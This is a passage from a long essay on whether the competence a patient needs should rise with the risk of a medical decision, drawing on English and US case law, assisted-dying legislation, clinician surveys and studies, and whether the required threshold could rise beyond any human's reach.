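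The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ended this flexibility with *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about taking children into care. Lord Hoffmann wrote that "there is only one civil standard of proof", and Lady Hale agreed that it doesn't change with the seriousness of an allegation or its consequences. The Act uses this standard for any legal proceedings about competence, so Shipsides and colleagues conclude that courts can no longer use a risk-evidence scale, on which the proof required rises with the stakes. Judges in competence cases have followed *Re B*. In 2020, one decided a case on evidence he described as delicately balanced but still "identifiably weighted to one side".

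In the formula from the discussion of mistaken assessments, H is the harm of honouring an incompetent choice and W is the wrong of overriding a competent one. Honouring the choice is better when the probability of competence is above H/(H + W), which is one half only when H and W are equal. So a court that always uses the balance of probabilities acts as though the two mistakes were equally bad, whether the decision is about a haircut or a ventilator. (The presumption of competence settles an exact tie in the patient's favour.) If all the evidence left a 66% chance that Joe was competent, a surgeon who wanted to be 90% sure would override his refusal, but a court would have to let him refuse.

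Given this, Lord Donaldson's rule that doubts should favour preserving life can hardly still apply, at least where the doubt is about competence. It may still matter when a patient is unconscious and no one knows whether an earlier refusal was meant to cover the present emergency, as in Miss T's case.

Judges can still be careful in grave cases. Lord Hoffmann said they should consider how likely a claim was at the outset, so an improbable claim needs better evidence to reach the same standard. On the same day, in *In the Matter of D* (2008), the House of Lords accepted that a court may sometimes have to look at the facts "more critically or more anxiously" before the standard is met. A court may therefore examine Joe's evidence more carefully, but it must still decide the case by which side is more likely to be right.

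A 2015 case tested this approach. A woman called C had refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a barristers' summary of the case, two psychiatrists were clear that she was incompetent. A jointly instructed expert disagreed, but his report had serious shortcomings and the judge gave it very little weight. Despite the psychiatrists' evidence and the likelihood that her choice would kill her, the judge found that the hospital hadn't shown she was incompetent.

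### The two investors again

Shipsides and colleagues also use section 3(4) to connect risk and competence in another way. In their example of the two investors, A risks a tiny part of his savings and B risks nearly everything he has. A has to understand that he might end up slightly richer or slightly poorer. B has to understand that he could lose almost all his money and may need to pay for care later, roughly what the care would cost, and how the loss would affect his ability to afford it.

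Suppose each man can keep five connected points in mind and weigh them (an invented measure). If A's decision involves three points and B's involves seven, A is competent and B isn't, though their abilities are the same. The assessor holds both men to the same standard, which is being able to use the information relevant to their decisions, and asks for no more proof from B than from A. B fails because his decision involves more information.

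This reading improves on the simpler version of the case, in which B had only one extra fact to learn, and it fits the Act's wording better than Lord Donaldson's sentence does. But how much more B has to understand depends on his circumstances and on who is explaining. If his pension would cover any care he needed, he no longer has to understand most of the extra points, even though he could still lose his life savings. A good assessor might also reduce four of the points to one: "If this goes wrong, you won't be able to pay anyone to look after you." Simple explanations, which the Act favours, therefore reduce the difference in complexity that is supposed to keep B's assessment stricter than A's.

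Shipsides and colleagues accept that their reading makes the law sensitive to risk only where risk and complexity rise together. The man with meningitis who refuses antibiotics faces a grave decision but has little to understand, so section 3(4) hardly raises the demands on him. On their reading, English law therefore treats him much as the proposal to replace risk with complexity would. This is a weakness only if his refusal ought to require more ability, and the arguments for that were not very strong.

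(These are also cases about medicine more than money. Older judge-made law, not the Act, governs whether someone was competent to enter into a contract, so an investment that B has already signed for could raise a different legal question.)

This reading handles the asymmetry more neatly. Joe must understand the foreseeable consequences of both having the operation and not having it, whichever answer he gives, so he can't be competent to accept if he lacks the information or ability he needs to refuse. In *An NHS Trust v X* (2021), which Shipsides and colleagues quote, Sir James Munby wrote that the courts ask whether an adult can make a decision about the treatment, rather than examining her competence to consent and her competence to refuse separately. The result is like den Hartogh's single threshold for the whole choice, except that the difficulty depends on what there is to understand,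 not on the size of the danger.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach later that year in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), its first case on competence under the Act. JB, a man with autism and impaired cognition, wanted a sexual relationship. The judges held that he had to be able to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must actually consent. They defined the decision and then asked what information was relevant to it, including the possible harm to somebody else. JB therefore had more to understand because the consequences could be serious, but the court applied no rule that serious decisions require greater mental ability.

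Lord Stephens, who wrote the judgment, also cited a line in the Act's code of practice, which says that understanding is "even more important" when a decision could have grave consequences. That could mean that the person needs to understand more, that others should be surer he understands, or that they should take more trouble to find out. A judge who preferred Lord Donaldson's sentence could find some support in the code, though it doesn't settle the matter against Shipsides and colleagues, whose view is also an interpretation of the Act.

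### A duty to find out

Very few questions about competence reach a court. At the bedside, section 5 of the Act protects a doctor who treats someone without consent if the doctor has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient is competent, reasonably believes that she isn't, and reasonably believes that the treatment is in her best interests. A judge might later decide that Miriam, bleeding and clouded by medication, was competent after all. Her surgeon could still have a defence if his belief was reasonable at the time. (Her card might defeat it. Lord Donaldson discussed a Canadian case in which a Witness's card refused blood in any circumstances, and he took such a refusal to bind doctors even once the patient can no longer speak.)

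What counts as reasonable can depend on the risk. Shipsides and colleagues think that when a patient may die and time is short, the threshold for reasonably believing that she is incompetent will "inevitably be set low", and the threshold for acting on her refusal will be higher. This looks very much like a risk-evidence scale. It disadvantages patients who refuse, whereas the flexible standard the Law Commission had in mind would have favoured them. So the claim that English law contains no such scale is safest if limited to decisions made in court.

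The European Court of Human Rights has developed a duty, based on the right to life, to investigate whether a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment is valid. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man who showed symptoms of mental disorder repeatedly refused such treatment. His doctors accepted the refusals without establishing whether they were valid, and he died. The court held that this failure violated the right to life.

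*Traskunova v Russia* (2022) concerned a woman whose mental illness had worsened during a clinical trial. Her doctors invited her to join a second trial, she agreed, and she died after taking part. The court found no evidence that the doctors had properly assessed whether she could make a rational decision about continuing.

The doctors in Ukraine had relied on a refusal and the doctors in Russia on a consent, so the duty depends on the danger to the patient, not on whether she disagrees with the doctor. Joe's consent to the dangerous drug trial would therefore have to be assessed as carefully as his refusal of the safe operation. Shipsides and colleagues call this a risk-investment scale because the effort put into the assessment rises with the risk, but the standard doesn't.

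The two judgments may also encourage a stricter standard. In both, the court wanted to remove the risk that a patient had decided without "a full understanding of what was involved", whereas in England a broad understanding is enough. A cautious hospital lawyer who reads the Strasbourg cases might advise doctors to test for something close to full understanding when a patient could die, which would in effect restore Lord Donaldson's scale. The duty doesn't require this. The doctors in *Arskaya* went wrong by not asking whether the man was competent, and a proper assessment could have found that he was.

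### When a minor refuses

In the judgment where he described the rule for adults, Sir James Munby also upheld a different rule for minors. He accepted that X, a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with sickle cell disease, was competent. Her lawyers argued that her refusal of blood should therefore be final, as an adult's would be, but he held that the High Court could still authorize a transfusion.

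The power to override a minor's refusal of treatment rests on two decisions of the Court of Appeal. *Re R* (1991) was about a fifteen-year-old whom doctors wanted to treat with antipsychotic drugs. She was lucid only on some days, and the judges found that she wasn't competent. *Re W* (1992) was about a sixteen-year-old with anorexia who refused to move to a specialist unit. By statute, a sixteen-year-old's consent to treatment is as effective as an adult's. The judges held that this gave W the power to consent but not to prevent treatment, because the court could consent instead. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from legal claims. The doctor needs only one, which can come from a competent minor, a parent or the court.

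Douglas cites both cases as examples of the acceptance-refusal asymmetry "or something close to it" in the courts. The qualification is right, because X's case differs from Joe's. On a sliding scale, Joe's refusal fails because he scores 60 and needs 75, and if he scored 80 it would bind his doctors. The court could override X until she turned eighteen, however well she understood her decision, even if she scored 95. The asymmetry in her case is in who holds the power to authorize treatment, not in how competent she has to be. Lawlor calls this an asymmetry of legal rights. Lord Donaldson himself wrote in *Re T* that *Re R* had "no application to adult patients".

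The cases also contain arguments about competence, which makes them easy to confuse with the sliding scale. In *Re W*, Lord Donaldson suggested that anorexia can create a compulsion to refuse treatment, so a patient who understands everything may still be unable to choose freely. This asymmetry has a specific cause, like Miss MB's fear of needles, and it could affect an adult too.

Judges have also expected minors to understand more than English law requires of adults. In a 1990 case, a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia knew that he would die without a blood transfusion. The judge found him incompetent because he didn't grasp what dying would be like, for himself or for the family watching him. Few adults would be confident of passing that test. The boy went on refusing, and when he turned eighteen he refused again and died.

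Neil Manson, who argued against Wilks's acrobat example, defends the rule about who may authorize treatment, which he calls transitional paternalism. Parents decide for a young child and an adult decides for herself. In between, Manson thinks, parents and child can share the power to permit treatment, like the holders of a joint bank account. If an adolescent wants a treatment that her parents oppose, such as contraception, a doctor can provide it on her consent alone. But since her parents or a court can also give permission, her refusal doesn't prevent a doctor from providing treatment she needs.

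This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is incoherent, and it doesn't rely on the false claim that refusing takes more intelligence than accepting. Manson's account is less convincing about why the sharing should last until eighteen. X may understand her illness better than many adults who refuse treatment, yet they are presumed competent while she needs a judge to agree with her. The best reason is probably that adolescents' values are still changing, and a fatal refusal leaves no time for that. But this is also true of some nineteen-year-olds, so the line is partly based on status, which the law has otherwise abandoned as a test of competence.

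The defence doesn't support a sliding scale for adults. Joe's parents no longer hold part of his authority to make decisions. If his sister can authorize surgery over his refusal, he shares a power that other adults hold alone, and the only explanation offered is that he isn't competent enough.

### New York and Massachusetts

Courts in the United States often use a standard of proof that the House of Lords rejected for civil cases. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stronger than the balance of probabilities but weaker than the criminal standard. In *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), New York's highest court held that the state must meet this standard to show that a psychiatric patient who refuses antipsychotic drugs is incompetent to make the decision, except in an emergency. (The contrast with England is sharp, because under the Mental Health Act 1983 doctors can give some detained patients psychiatric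 treatment that they competently refuse.)

"Clear and convincing" evidence has no official number, but suppose it means a 75% probability that the patient is incompetent. She then keeps the decision unless the chance that she is competent falls below 25%. In the formula, H/(H + W) equals one quarter when W is three times H, so the rule implies that wrongly overriding a patient is three times as bad as wrongly deferring to her. If New York applied this standard to Joe and the evidence left a 40% chance that he was competent, his refusal would stand, whereas it would not under the English standard.

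New York also varies how many clinicians must check a patient's competence. Under its health care proxy law, a patient can appoint someone, called a proxy, to decide for her if a clinician finds her incompetent. If the proxy wants to stop life-sustaining treatment, a second clinician must confirm the finding. The definition of competence stays the same, but the second check protects the patient from too easily losing the right to make a grave decision.

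A Massachusetts court noted the practical asymmetry between consent and refusal in *Lane v. Candura* (1978), before philosophers debated it. A 77-year-old widow with a gangrenous leg had agreed to an amputation and then changed her mind. The judges observed that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent. They thought her decision was unfortunate but found her competent to make it.

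### Assisted dying

Recent proposals on assisted dying in England and New York mostly add people to check competence rather than raise the standard, even though a person who meets it will probably die. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which covers England and Wales, uses the definition of competence in the Mental Capacity Act. Early in 2025 a committee of MPs rejected an amendment that would have replaced this definition with a more demanding test written for assisted dying. Under the bill as the House of Commons passed it that June, two doctors and then a panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker must each be satisfied that the person is competent. The House of Lords began examining the bill in committee in November 2025.

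In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Medical Aid in Dying Act, which defines competence much as the state's proxy law does. In December the governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign it on condition that legislators added safeguards, including a requirement that every applicant see a psychiatrist or psychologist. Under most of the older American laws modelled on Oregon's, doctors refer an applicant to one only if they have doubts.

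The English bill does shift the burden of proof. If Ruth were terminally ill and wanted her ventilator switched off, her doctors would have to stop treating her unless they could show that she was incompetent. If she asked for a lethal drug instead, nobody could provide it until several people were satisfied that she was competent. She would need the same ability in both cases, and would expect to die in both, so the stakes alone can't explain the stricter requirement. It probably reflects the difference between leaving someone's body alone and helping her to die.

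## Do clinicians ask more of patients when the stakes are higher?

Judges see very few patients like Joe. A doctor usually decides whether he is competent, so a sliding scale could determine what happens to him even though the Mental Capacity Act does not include one. Researchers have looked for such a scale through experiments, surveys, interviews and studies on hospital wards. They have found signs of one, but it is often hard to tell whether a doctor is requiring more ability or only wants better evidence of it.

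### Two videos

In 2006 Kim, Caine, Swan and Appelbaum published *Do clinicians follow a risk-sensitive model of capacity-determination?*, which reports an experiment with 99 clinicians. Each clinician watched a video of an interview about someone's competence to join a clinical trial. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to a video about a medication trial and the other 47 to one about a neurosurgery trial.

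The clinicians' judgments differed between the two trials by more than chance would readily explain. The difference was linked to how risky they thought each trial was, and the researchers concluded that clinicians require more competence when they see more risk. But clinicians who had watched the same video also disagreed a good deal, so the result for the person on the video depended partly on which clinician was judging. The researchers couldn't explain this disagreement by differences in the clinicians.

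Berens and Kim cite this experiment when they write that clinicians widely accept and use the sliding scale, but it supports a narrower claim. Random assignment gives good reason to think the choice of trial caused the difference. However, neurosurgery may also be harder to understand than a pill, so some clinicians may have been responding to difficulty. The link with perceived risk is some evidence against this, but a clinician who finds a trial confusing may also rate it as dangerous.

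Another problem is that the clinicians could not ask the person on the video any further questions. A clinician who only wanted better evidence for neurosurgery could therefore have given the same verdicts as one who required more ability. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to show both a longer interview in which the person did equally well, since only the clinician who wanted better evidence might then have changed her mind.

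Both videos were also about consent. If the clinicians were using a sliding scale, it made it harder to agree to something dangerous, like the drug trial Joe was invited to join. The experiment didn't test whether the clinicians would be stricter with him for refusing a safe operation.

### What Swiss doctors say they do

Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2014) did ask about refusal in a Swiss survey, reported in *Medical decision-making capacity*. They sent a questionnaire to 3,500 doctors of all specialties and analysed 763 replies. When asked in general terms, 73.7% of the doctors said that the severity of a decision's consequences was rather or very relevant to how they evaluate competence.

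The questionnaire then described a patient much like Joe, whose competence is in doubt. Chemotherapy has a 70% chance of stopping his tumour for good, and without it he will probably die within a few months. The doctors had to say when they would apply higher standards "in terms of mental abilities". Only 31.7% said they would do so if he refused, while 66.8% said they would be equally strict whether he accepted or refused. Even among the 305 doctors who had called consequences *very* relevant, 177 would be equally strict and 125 would require more for a refusal.

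Hermann and colleagues suggest that the case made the asymmetry obvious, and that many doctors then found it hard to accept. That may be right, but the doctors needn't have been inconsistent. The general question covers every way consequences could matter, such as spending longer with the patient, whereas the chemotherapy question is only about ability. A doctor who agrees with Pugh could call consequences very relevant and still hold consent and refusal to the same standard. So could a doctor who agrees with den Hartogh and sets one threshold for the whole choice, even if that threshold is much higher for chemotherapy than for cough medicine. The 66.8% therefore can't all count as opponents of the sliding scale. The 31.7% are better evidence, because they said they would require more *ability* of a patient who refuses.

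In a second case, the same patient has turned down chemotherapy and asks for assisted suicide. Of the doctors, 36.2% would require more ability than for the refusal, and 57.9% would require the same. The patient will probably die soon either way, so the stricter group must be responding to something besides the risk of death. Some doctors (16.4%) said they would have to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was his best option before they found him competent. This condition is an outcome test, and Hermann and colleagues call it unduly paternalistic. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so some doctors must have given more than one answer.)

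These findings are based on what doctors say about imaginary patients. Only 22% of recipients returned the questionnaire, hospital doctors were over-represented, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, which surveyed doctors in Japan, Britain and the United States, warns that doctors who read a short description in such studies are judging from "an extremely limited understanding of the patient".

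Real assessments in Switzerland seem to be fairly informal. Most doctors in the survey had never heard of the MacCAT-T structured interview, and only 2.5% used any instrument designed for assessing competence, so probably few of them deliberately adjust a pass mark. About 61% of the doctors who set time aside to assess competence rarely or never tell the patient they are doing so. This is a problem for Lawlor's defence of the honest offer, which depends on a nurse being able to tell the patient in advance that a refusal may lead to a closer look.

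### Whose values set the standard?

The Swiss team also compared the doctors' personal values with their use of risk-relative standards (Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno, 2015, *Physicians' personal values in determining medical decision-making capacity*). Doctors who gave relatively high importance to achievement, control over resources, protecting their public image and not upsetting other people were more likely to apply a stricter standard to riskier choices. Those who cared strongly about pleasure, following rules and justice for everyone were more likely to apply the same standard regardless of risk.

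A survey of this kind shows only that certain values and certain answers are correlated, not that one causes the other. With so many values to compare, some of the correlations could be due to chance. Perhaps doctors who worry about their image are afraid of being blamed if a patient dies after refusing treatment, but the survey can't establish that. Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno say only that personal values are "of some significance".

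Saks worried that evaluators would use their own values to define harm. The survey suggests that values may also influence whether a doctor uses a sliding scale at all, so whether Joe's refusal is accepted could depend on which doctor is on duty. About a quarter of the doctors didn't recognize that their values affected their judgments of competence.

### The woman who could choose her food

*Difficult Capacity Cases* comes closer to real decisions. In 2018 its researchers interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists, who assess patients on the medical and surgical wards of general hospitals. Thirteen worked in England, ten in Scotland and three in New Zealand. The researchers asked each to recall one or two patients whose competence had been hard to judge, and the psychiatrists described 73 cases in total.

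Several of the psychiatrists said that a riskier decision requires more ability, and spoke of setting the bar or shifting the threshold. Others said they would want more evidence of intact ability. Some were uncomfortable about how this fits with the presumption of competence, because a patient with cognitive impairment who makes a risky choice may have to prove that she is competent. They broadly agreed that when the risk is greater, they must assess the patient more intensively and try every way of supporting her.

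In one case, the threshold for competence appears to have fallen with the estimated risk. A woman with anorexia also had trouble swallowing, and an assessor found her incompetent to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought. A psychiatrist assessed her again and found her competent. The lower estimate of risk seems to have been an important reason for the different finding.

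On a sliding scale, this is what should happen when the food turns out to be safer. But the second assessor was a different person, and the staff had also become more flexible about her mealtimes, which may have made her calmer or more willing to talk. A simpler possibility is that both assessors applied the same test at the same threshold. If she had insisted all along that the food was fairly safe, the first assessor might have taken this as a failure to appreciate the danger. Once the therapist had revised the estimate, the same belief would have been correct, and she would have passed.

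The psychiatrists didn't treat every alarming choice as a sign of incompetence. One assessed a man with chronic pain from an old leg injury who, like the hypothetical Maude, wanted an amputation, though his surgeon preferred to keep treating the leg. The psychiatrist thought the man had a paranoid personality disorder and cared more about winning the argument than about a good result. But the psychiatrist also thought he had always made decisions this way, and found him competent. The man had the amputation and did very well, apparently because he was determined to prove he had been right to demand it.

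Interviews like these can show how experienced assessors think, including that both kinds of scale are in use, but not how common either is, because the psychiatrists chose their hardest cases and described them from memory. Assessors elsewhere may also think differently. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, an interview study from Sweden, found that psychiatrists mentioned medically imprudent decisions as a sign of incompetence only when discussing psychiatric patients. Although Swedish law doesn't make incompetence a condition of involuntary treatment, the psychiatrists also tended to regard anyone who qualified for it as incompetent, which is closer to the old status test than to a sliding scale.

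### Who gets assessed at all

*Going home?*, an ethnographic study, compared what hospital staff said in interviews with what they did when people with dementia were due to leave hospital. The staff didn't always follow the functional approach. Their fears about what would happen to a patient influenced their judgments of her competence, and they were likely to find her incompetent if she disagreed with the team. If she agreed, they tended not to assess her, so their standard of competence usually didn't affect her. A liaison psychiatry nurse thought it would be better to assess everyone routinely than to wait until "we want to make a decision that the person's not going to like".

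The Swiss doctors described themselves differently. While 43.3% said that disagreement with their recommendation would usually or always make them question a patient's competence, 64% said this of a desperate patient who immediately and uncritically accepts every treatment. The two studies involved different countries and patients, so they don't contradict each other. But doctors can see the danger of uncritical agreement more easily when answering a questionnaire than on a busy ward, where a patient who agrees causes no difficulty.

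Observation can show what staff do as well as what they say, but not why a particular patient failed the assessment. People with dementia who disagree with the team may be more likely to misunderstand their situation, as in den Hartogh's comparison with wrong answers to a calculation. The team may also have held them to a higher standard or disliked their answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could have assessors interview patients who agree and patients who disagree in the same way, without learning what each had decided. That would be hard because patients tend to mention their decisions.

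Recent work doesn't come close to making such a comparison. Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026), in *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, checked the records of 18 psychiatric patients in an English hospital. Thirteen had agreed to the standard physical examination, heart tracing and blood tests, and five had refused at least one of them. None of the five had a competence assessment recorded at the time. Five patients are very few, and staff may have assessed them without recording it. Still, the audit suggests that refusing doesn't always lead to extra scrutiny, at least when patients refuse something routine.

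In *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments*, Martins (2025) argues that adolescents need the same skills to refuse treatment as to accept it, though the skills should be "more solid and profound" for a refusal. This is a claim about what ought to happen, and Martins encourages field research on how it works in practice.

### What the guidance tells them to do

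Clinicians may also confuse the two kinds of scale because their teaching materials equate them. An older article for psychiatrists on MDedge, a medical website, says that a patient's refusal of a feeding tube would call for a rigorous evaluation, and adds "high-threshold capacity" in brackets, as if the two were the same. The article also applies the rule to consent, so that a 95-year-old with heart failure who *consents* to a liver transplant should face the rigorous evaluation, while more lenient criteria apply if he refuses.

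Guidance for ambulance crews more clearly separates the abilities a patient needs from the precautions a crew takes. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) discusses patients in the United States who may have a life-threatening emergency but decline treatment or transport. The crew should look for the usual four abilities. Because of the danger, they should also complete a checklist that includes two full sets of vital signs, a blood glucose reading and a heart tracing, ask the patient what could happen if she accepts and if she declines, call a supervising doctor, and keep a detailed record. If an overdose patient wakes up after an antidote and is competent, even briefly, the crew must respect a refusal.

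So far this is a risk-investment scale. But McNeilly and colleagues also say that if the crew are still unsure about the patient's competence after calling the doctor, they should do what they believe is best for her, which usually means taking her to hospital. This is a risk-evidence scale, and it resolves doubt against the person who refuses, whereas the presumption of competence would resolve it in her favour. Probably the best argument for the rule is that a crew at the roadside can't come back tomorrow with a psychiatrist.

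More scrutiny may also favour transport. McNeilly and colleagues mention some evidence that high-risk patients are more likely to be transported when the crew calls the supervising doctor. The doctor may be noticing incompetence that the crew missed, persuading competent patients to go, or giving a nervous crew permission to overrule them. Pugh wants better evidence because it should reduce mistakes about competence in both directions, but a rise in transport doesn't show whether those mistakes have fallen. Crews also don't always do the checks. McNeilly and colleagues cite a study in which 32% of refusals had no record of the patient's competence or of conditions that might have impaired it.

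### Does practice support the theory?

Clinicians' practice varies, which weakens the argument that the sliding scale fits what they already do. A critic of the scale could also appeal to practice by citing the Swiss doctors who rejected a higher standard for refusing chemotherapy.

Clinicians could all agree and still be wrong. When doctors commonly overrode refusals they disagreed with, a theory that fitted their practice would have supported outcome tests. Some influences on present practice also have little to do with what patients need in order to decide. The liaison psychiatrists said they feared being sued or criticized if a patient came to harm. That fear would make an assessor stricter about dangerous refusals whether or not a stricter standard was justified.

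The agreement between theory and practice isn't independent evidence either. More than one of the psychiatrists who used a sliding scale referred to literature that supports it. A psychiatrist who now raises the threshold for a risky refusal may only be applying what he has read in Buchanan and Brock.

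## Can the stakes be so high that no human is competent?

Joe needs a score of 75 to refuse his operation and has only 60, but other people score 75, and he might do so himself on a better day. A sliding scale doesn't guarantee that the required score is one people can reach. If the required ability keeps rising with the stakes, it may eventually exceed what any human can manage, and then no one is competent to make the decision.

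Whether the stakes can be too high for any human to be competent depends on how the required ability rises with the stakes. Let t(r) be the ability a person needs when r lives are at stake, and suppose the ablest human alive scores 95 out of 100. An uncapped scale could be, for example, t(r) = 30 + 10 log10(r), so every tenfold increase in lives adds ten points. The threshold reaches 95 at about 3 million lives, and above that nobody qualifies. A capped scale could be, for example, t(r) = 90 − 60/(1 + r). This threshold climbs quickly, then flattens out and never quite reaches 90, so somebody always qualifies.

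| Lives at stake | Uncapped threshold | Capped threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 84.5 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 89.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | just under 90 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | just under 90 |

A capped scale can be strict, and this one is stricter than the uncapped scale until about a million lives are at stake. The cap also guarantees less than it seems to, because if only one adult in fifty scores 85 or more, the other 49 fail once eleven lives are at stake. The uncapped formula has a stranger defect. Above ten million lives, it requires a score above 100, which doesn't correspond to any level of ability.

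### What supporters of the scale say about its top

Berens and Kim sorted the debate into 26 arguments and replies, none of which is that the threshold might rise too high for anyone to meet. The closest are Wicclair's fear that paternalistic assessors will set unattainable standards and the complaint, in two of the 41 publications, that nobody knows where to put the threshold. This is probably because these writers had patients in mind. The worst that can ordinarily happen to Joe is that he dies, so his scale doesn't need to cover anything worse.

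Drane's scheme has only three tiers, so even the most dangerous choice requires no more than the strictest standard. Miriam, the Jehovah's Witness, could meet that standard if she were thinking clearly.

Buchanan and Brock illustrate low, moderate and high levels of competence but do not quantify the highest. Brock's reply to the charge of tautology implies some limit, because an assessor has to find a shortfall in the patient's understanding or reasoning, so a patient with none could never be found incompetent. But every patient has some shortfall, and den Hartogh points out that few people would be competent to decide anything if we allowed no imperfection.

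Grisso and Appelbaum's image of a balance is more open to this problem. Manduca-Barone (2015), in *The Ethically Required Level of Mental Capacity Needed for Consent to Participate*, quotes their fuller description, in which one cup holds autonomy and the other protection. The patient is competent if the interest in respecting her autonomy outweighs the interest in protecting her from the harmful consequences of her "decision-making incapacities". The weight in the protection cup therefore depends on those incapacities as well as on the danger.

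A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows how the threshold could rise beyond human reach. Suppose protection has weight r × (100 − the patient's score), where r is the level of risk, and autonomy has weight 50. The two weights are equal at a score of 100 − 50/r, which is the threshold for competence. It is 50 when r is 1, 75 when r is 2, and 95 when r is 10. If no human scores above 95, nobody passes once r exceeds 10. This curve also levels off, but at a perfect score of 100.

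The weight of autonomy need not stay at 50, however. Buchanan and Brock, whom Manduca-Barone also quotes, think the value of self-determination to a patient can vary with the choice. If that value doubles whenever the danger doubles, the threshold doesn't move. The two might rise roughly together in Ruth's decision about life support. They can't for a hypothetical engineer, Nadia, who runs a cracked dam above a city of five million people. Far more is at stake in her decision than in Joe's, but her interest in running her own life is no greater than his.

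Den Hartogh sets no maximum either, but his account makes a ceiling easier to avoid. Besides ability and risk, he considers how closely a decision expresses the person's values and how invasive interference would be. Making someone wear a moped helmet is a minor intrusion, but locking him up or medicating him by force is a serious one. These considerations can support a patient's authority over a very dangerous choice even when no one could have enough ability to offset the danger.

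### Does the presumption of competence act as a cap?

The legal presumption that adults are competent doesn't by itself keep the threshold within their reach. It determines who bears the burden of proof, not how much ability a decision requires. If a decision requires an ability score of 97 and everyone knows that nobody scores above 95, anyone can rebut the presumption for every adult.

The reasons for having the presumption are more helpful. Den Hartogh thinks that people can take each other seriously and treat each other as moral equals only if they start from it. A scale on which no patient could ever decide about life support would abandon that equality for the decisions patients care about most. Roberts's complaint that many theories of autonomy disqualify too many ordinary patients applies just as well to a scale with an unreachable top. (Hawkins and Charland's inclusivity constraint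 is less useful here, because most adults can be competent most of the time even if nobody is competent once in a while.)

So there are good reasons to cap the competence required for decisions about one's own life at a level ordinary adults can reach, not just the most able. These reasons hardly apply to Nadia. Few people think any ordinary adult is entitled to decide what happens to a city, and a man the police keep out of the control room has no reason to feel insulted.

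Nadia's authority comes from her job. Den Hartogh borrows an example from John Locke of a sergeant who may order a soldier to advance but not to empty his pockets. A sliding scale would suggest roughly the reverse, since the first order risks the soldier's life and the second only his small change. An army may well want abler sergeants where more lives depend on them. But it gives them authority because somebody has to give orders in a battle, and it has to fill the post even if no candidate is good enough.

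### Consent to what nobody understands

A decision can also be too hard for anyone to make competently, whatever the stakes. One argument against Buchanan and Brock makes this point with experimental therapies. Buchanan and Brock say that a five-year-old may choose between a hamburger and a hot dog but not invest a large sum, because the investment is riskier *and* the information is more complex. This suggests that the standard of competence rises partly because the riskier choice is intellectually harder.

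Manduca-Barone describes a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who has at most six months to live. Chemotherapy might help him last out the year, but he wants to join a high-risk trial of a new drug instead. Nobody yet knows how well the drug works, and two ways of deciding what he must understand both seem to give the wrong result. If he must understand the drug's actual risks and benefits, nobody could ever consent to an experimental treatment, because even the doctors don't know them. If he only has to understand what researchers already know, he has less to learn than he would about an established drug, so consenting to the experiment would take less ability than choosing between two standard treatments.

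High stakes need not make everyone incompetent, because a person can understand that something is unknown. In *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, Bromwich and Rid say that researchers should disclose "known unknowns", such as possible side effects that nobody has seen yet. They defend a view of consent on which participants must understand the facts that matter to their decision, but need not understand everything. The man with pancreatic cancer can meet that standard if he realizes that the drug may do nothing for him or may shorten his life, and that no one can tell him how likely either is.

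He has at least as much to understand as a patient choosing between standard treatments. He is comparing the trial with chemotherapy, so he needs the main facts about chemotherapy as well. He may also need to know that chance, not his doctor, will determine which treatment he gets.

Many people who join trials don't understand them this well. Bromwich and Rid cite an interview study in which 63 of 263 participants saw no risk in the research, and another 37 mentioned only the risks of the standard treatment that came with it. They also cite a review which found that in 14 of 23 studies, at most half of the participants could name or recognize a trial's risks, and in 11 of 17, at most half understood that chance would determine their treatment. Palmer (2026), in *Autonomy, Desperation, and Consent in Experimental Medicine*, writes that desperately ill people often expect to benefit personally,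 even when the form they sign explicitly promises no benefit.

A competent person can get the facts wrong, so these findings don't show that the participants lacked the ability to understand. Some of the studies may have measured memory instead of understanding. Bromwich and Rid also think researchers could explain risks better, for example with plain language, pictures, and frequencies in place of percentages.

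Bromwich and Rid's own proposal makes the consent process more demanding as the risk rises, but requires the same understanding throughout. A researcher running a study with three blood draws can explain it clearly and accept a yes. If the study includes a lumbar puncture purely for research, she might ask the participant why he is willing to have it. In an early trial of a brain cancer drug, someone independent of the study might ask him a set of validated questions before taking his consent. A participant can pass at every level of risk. Bromwich and Rid accept, however, that the extra checks may delay or stifle some valuable research.

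By contrast, *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for investigators, says that riskier decisions may call for a higher standard of competence. Someone might then be competent to give one interview about a day programme but not to enter a randomized trial. That may often be true, but the trial is also harder to understand, so the example doesn't show that risk raised the standard.

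Buchanan and Brock's scale wouldn't require anything close to the highest level of competence for many trials anyway. Medical ethicists commonly hold that a trial is acceptable only if experts are genuinely uncertain which of the treatments it compares is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. When this condition holds, joining the trial is expected to be about as good for the patient as having the standard treatment, and the scale requires only moderate competence for a choice that is about as good as its alternatives. Manduca-Barone objects that the scale therefore gives desperate patients no extra protection. The dissertation argues that terminally ill people do need greater decision-making ability to consent to research than to treatment for the same disease, but for reasons other than risk. It proposes that an advocate with no connection to the study should talk with the patient,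 assess and build up his competence, and take his consent.

### When the surrogate fails too

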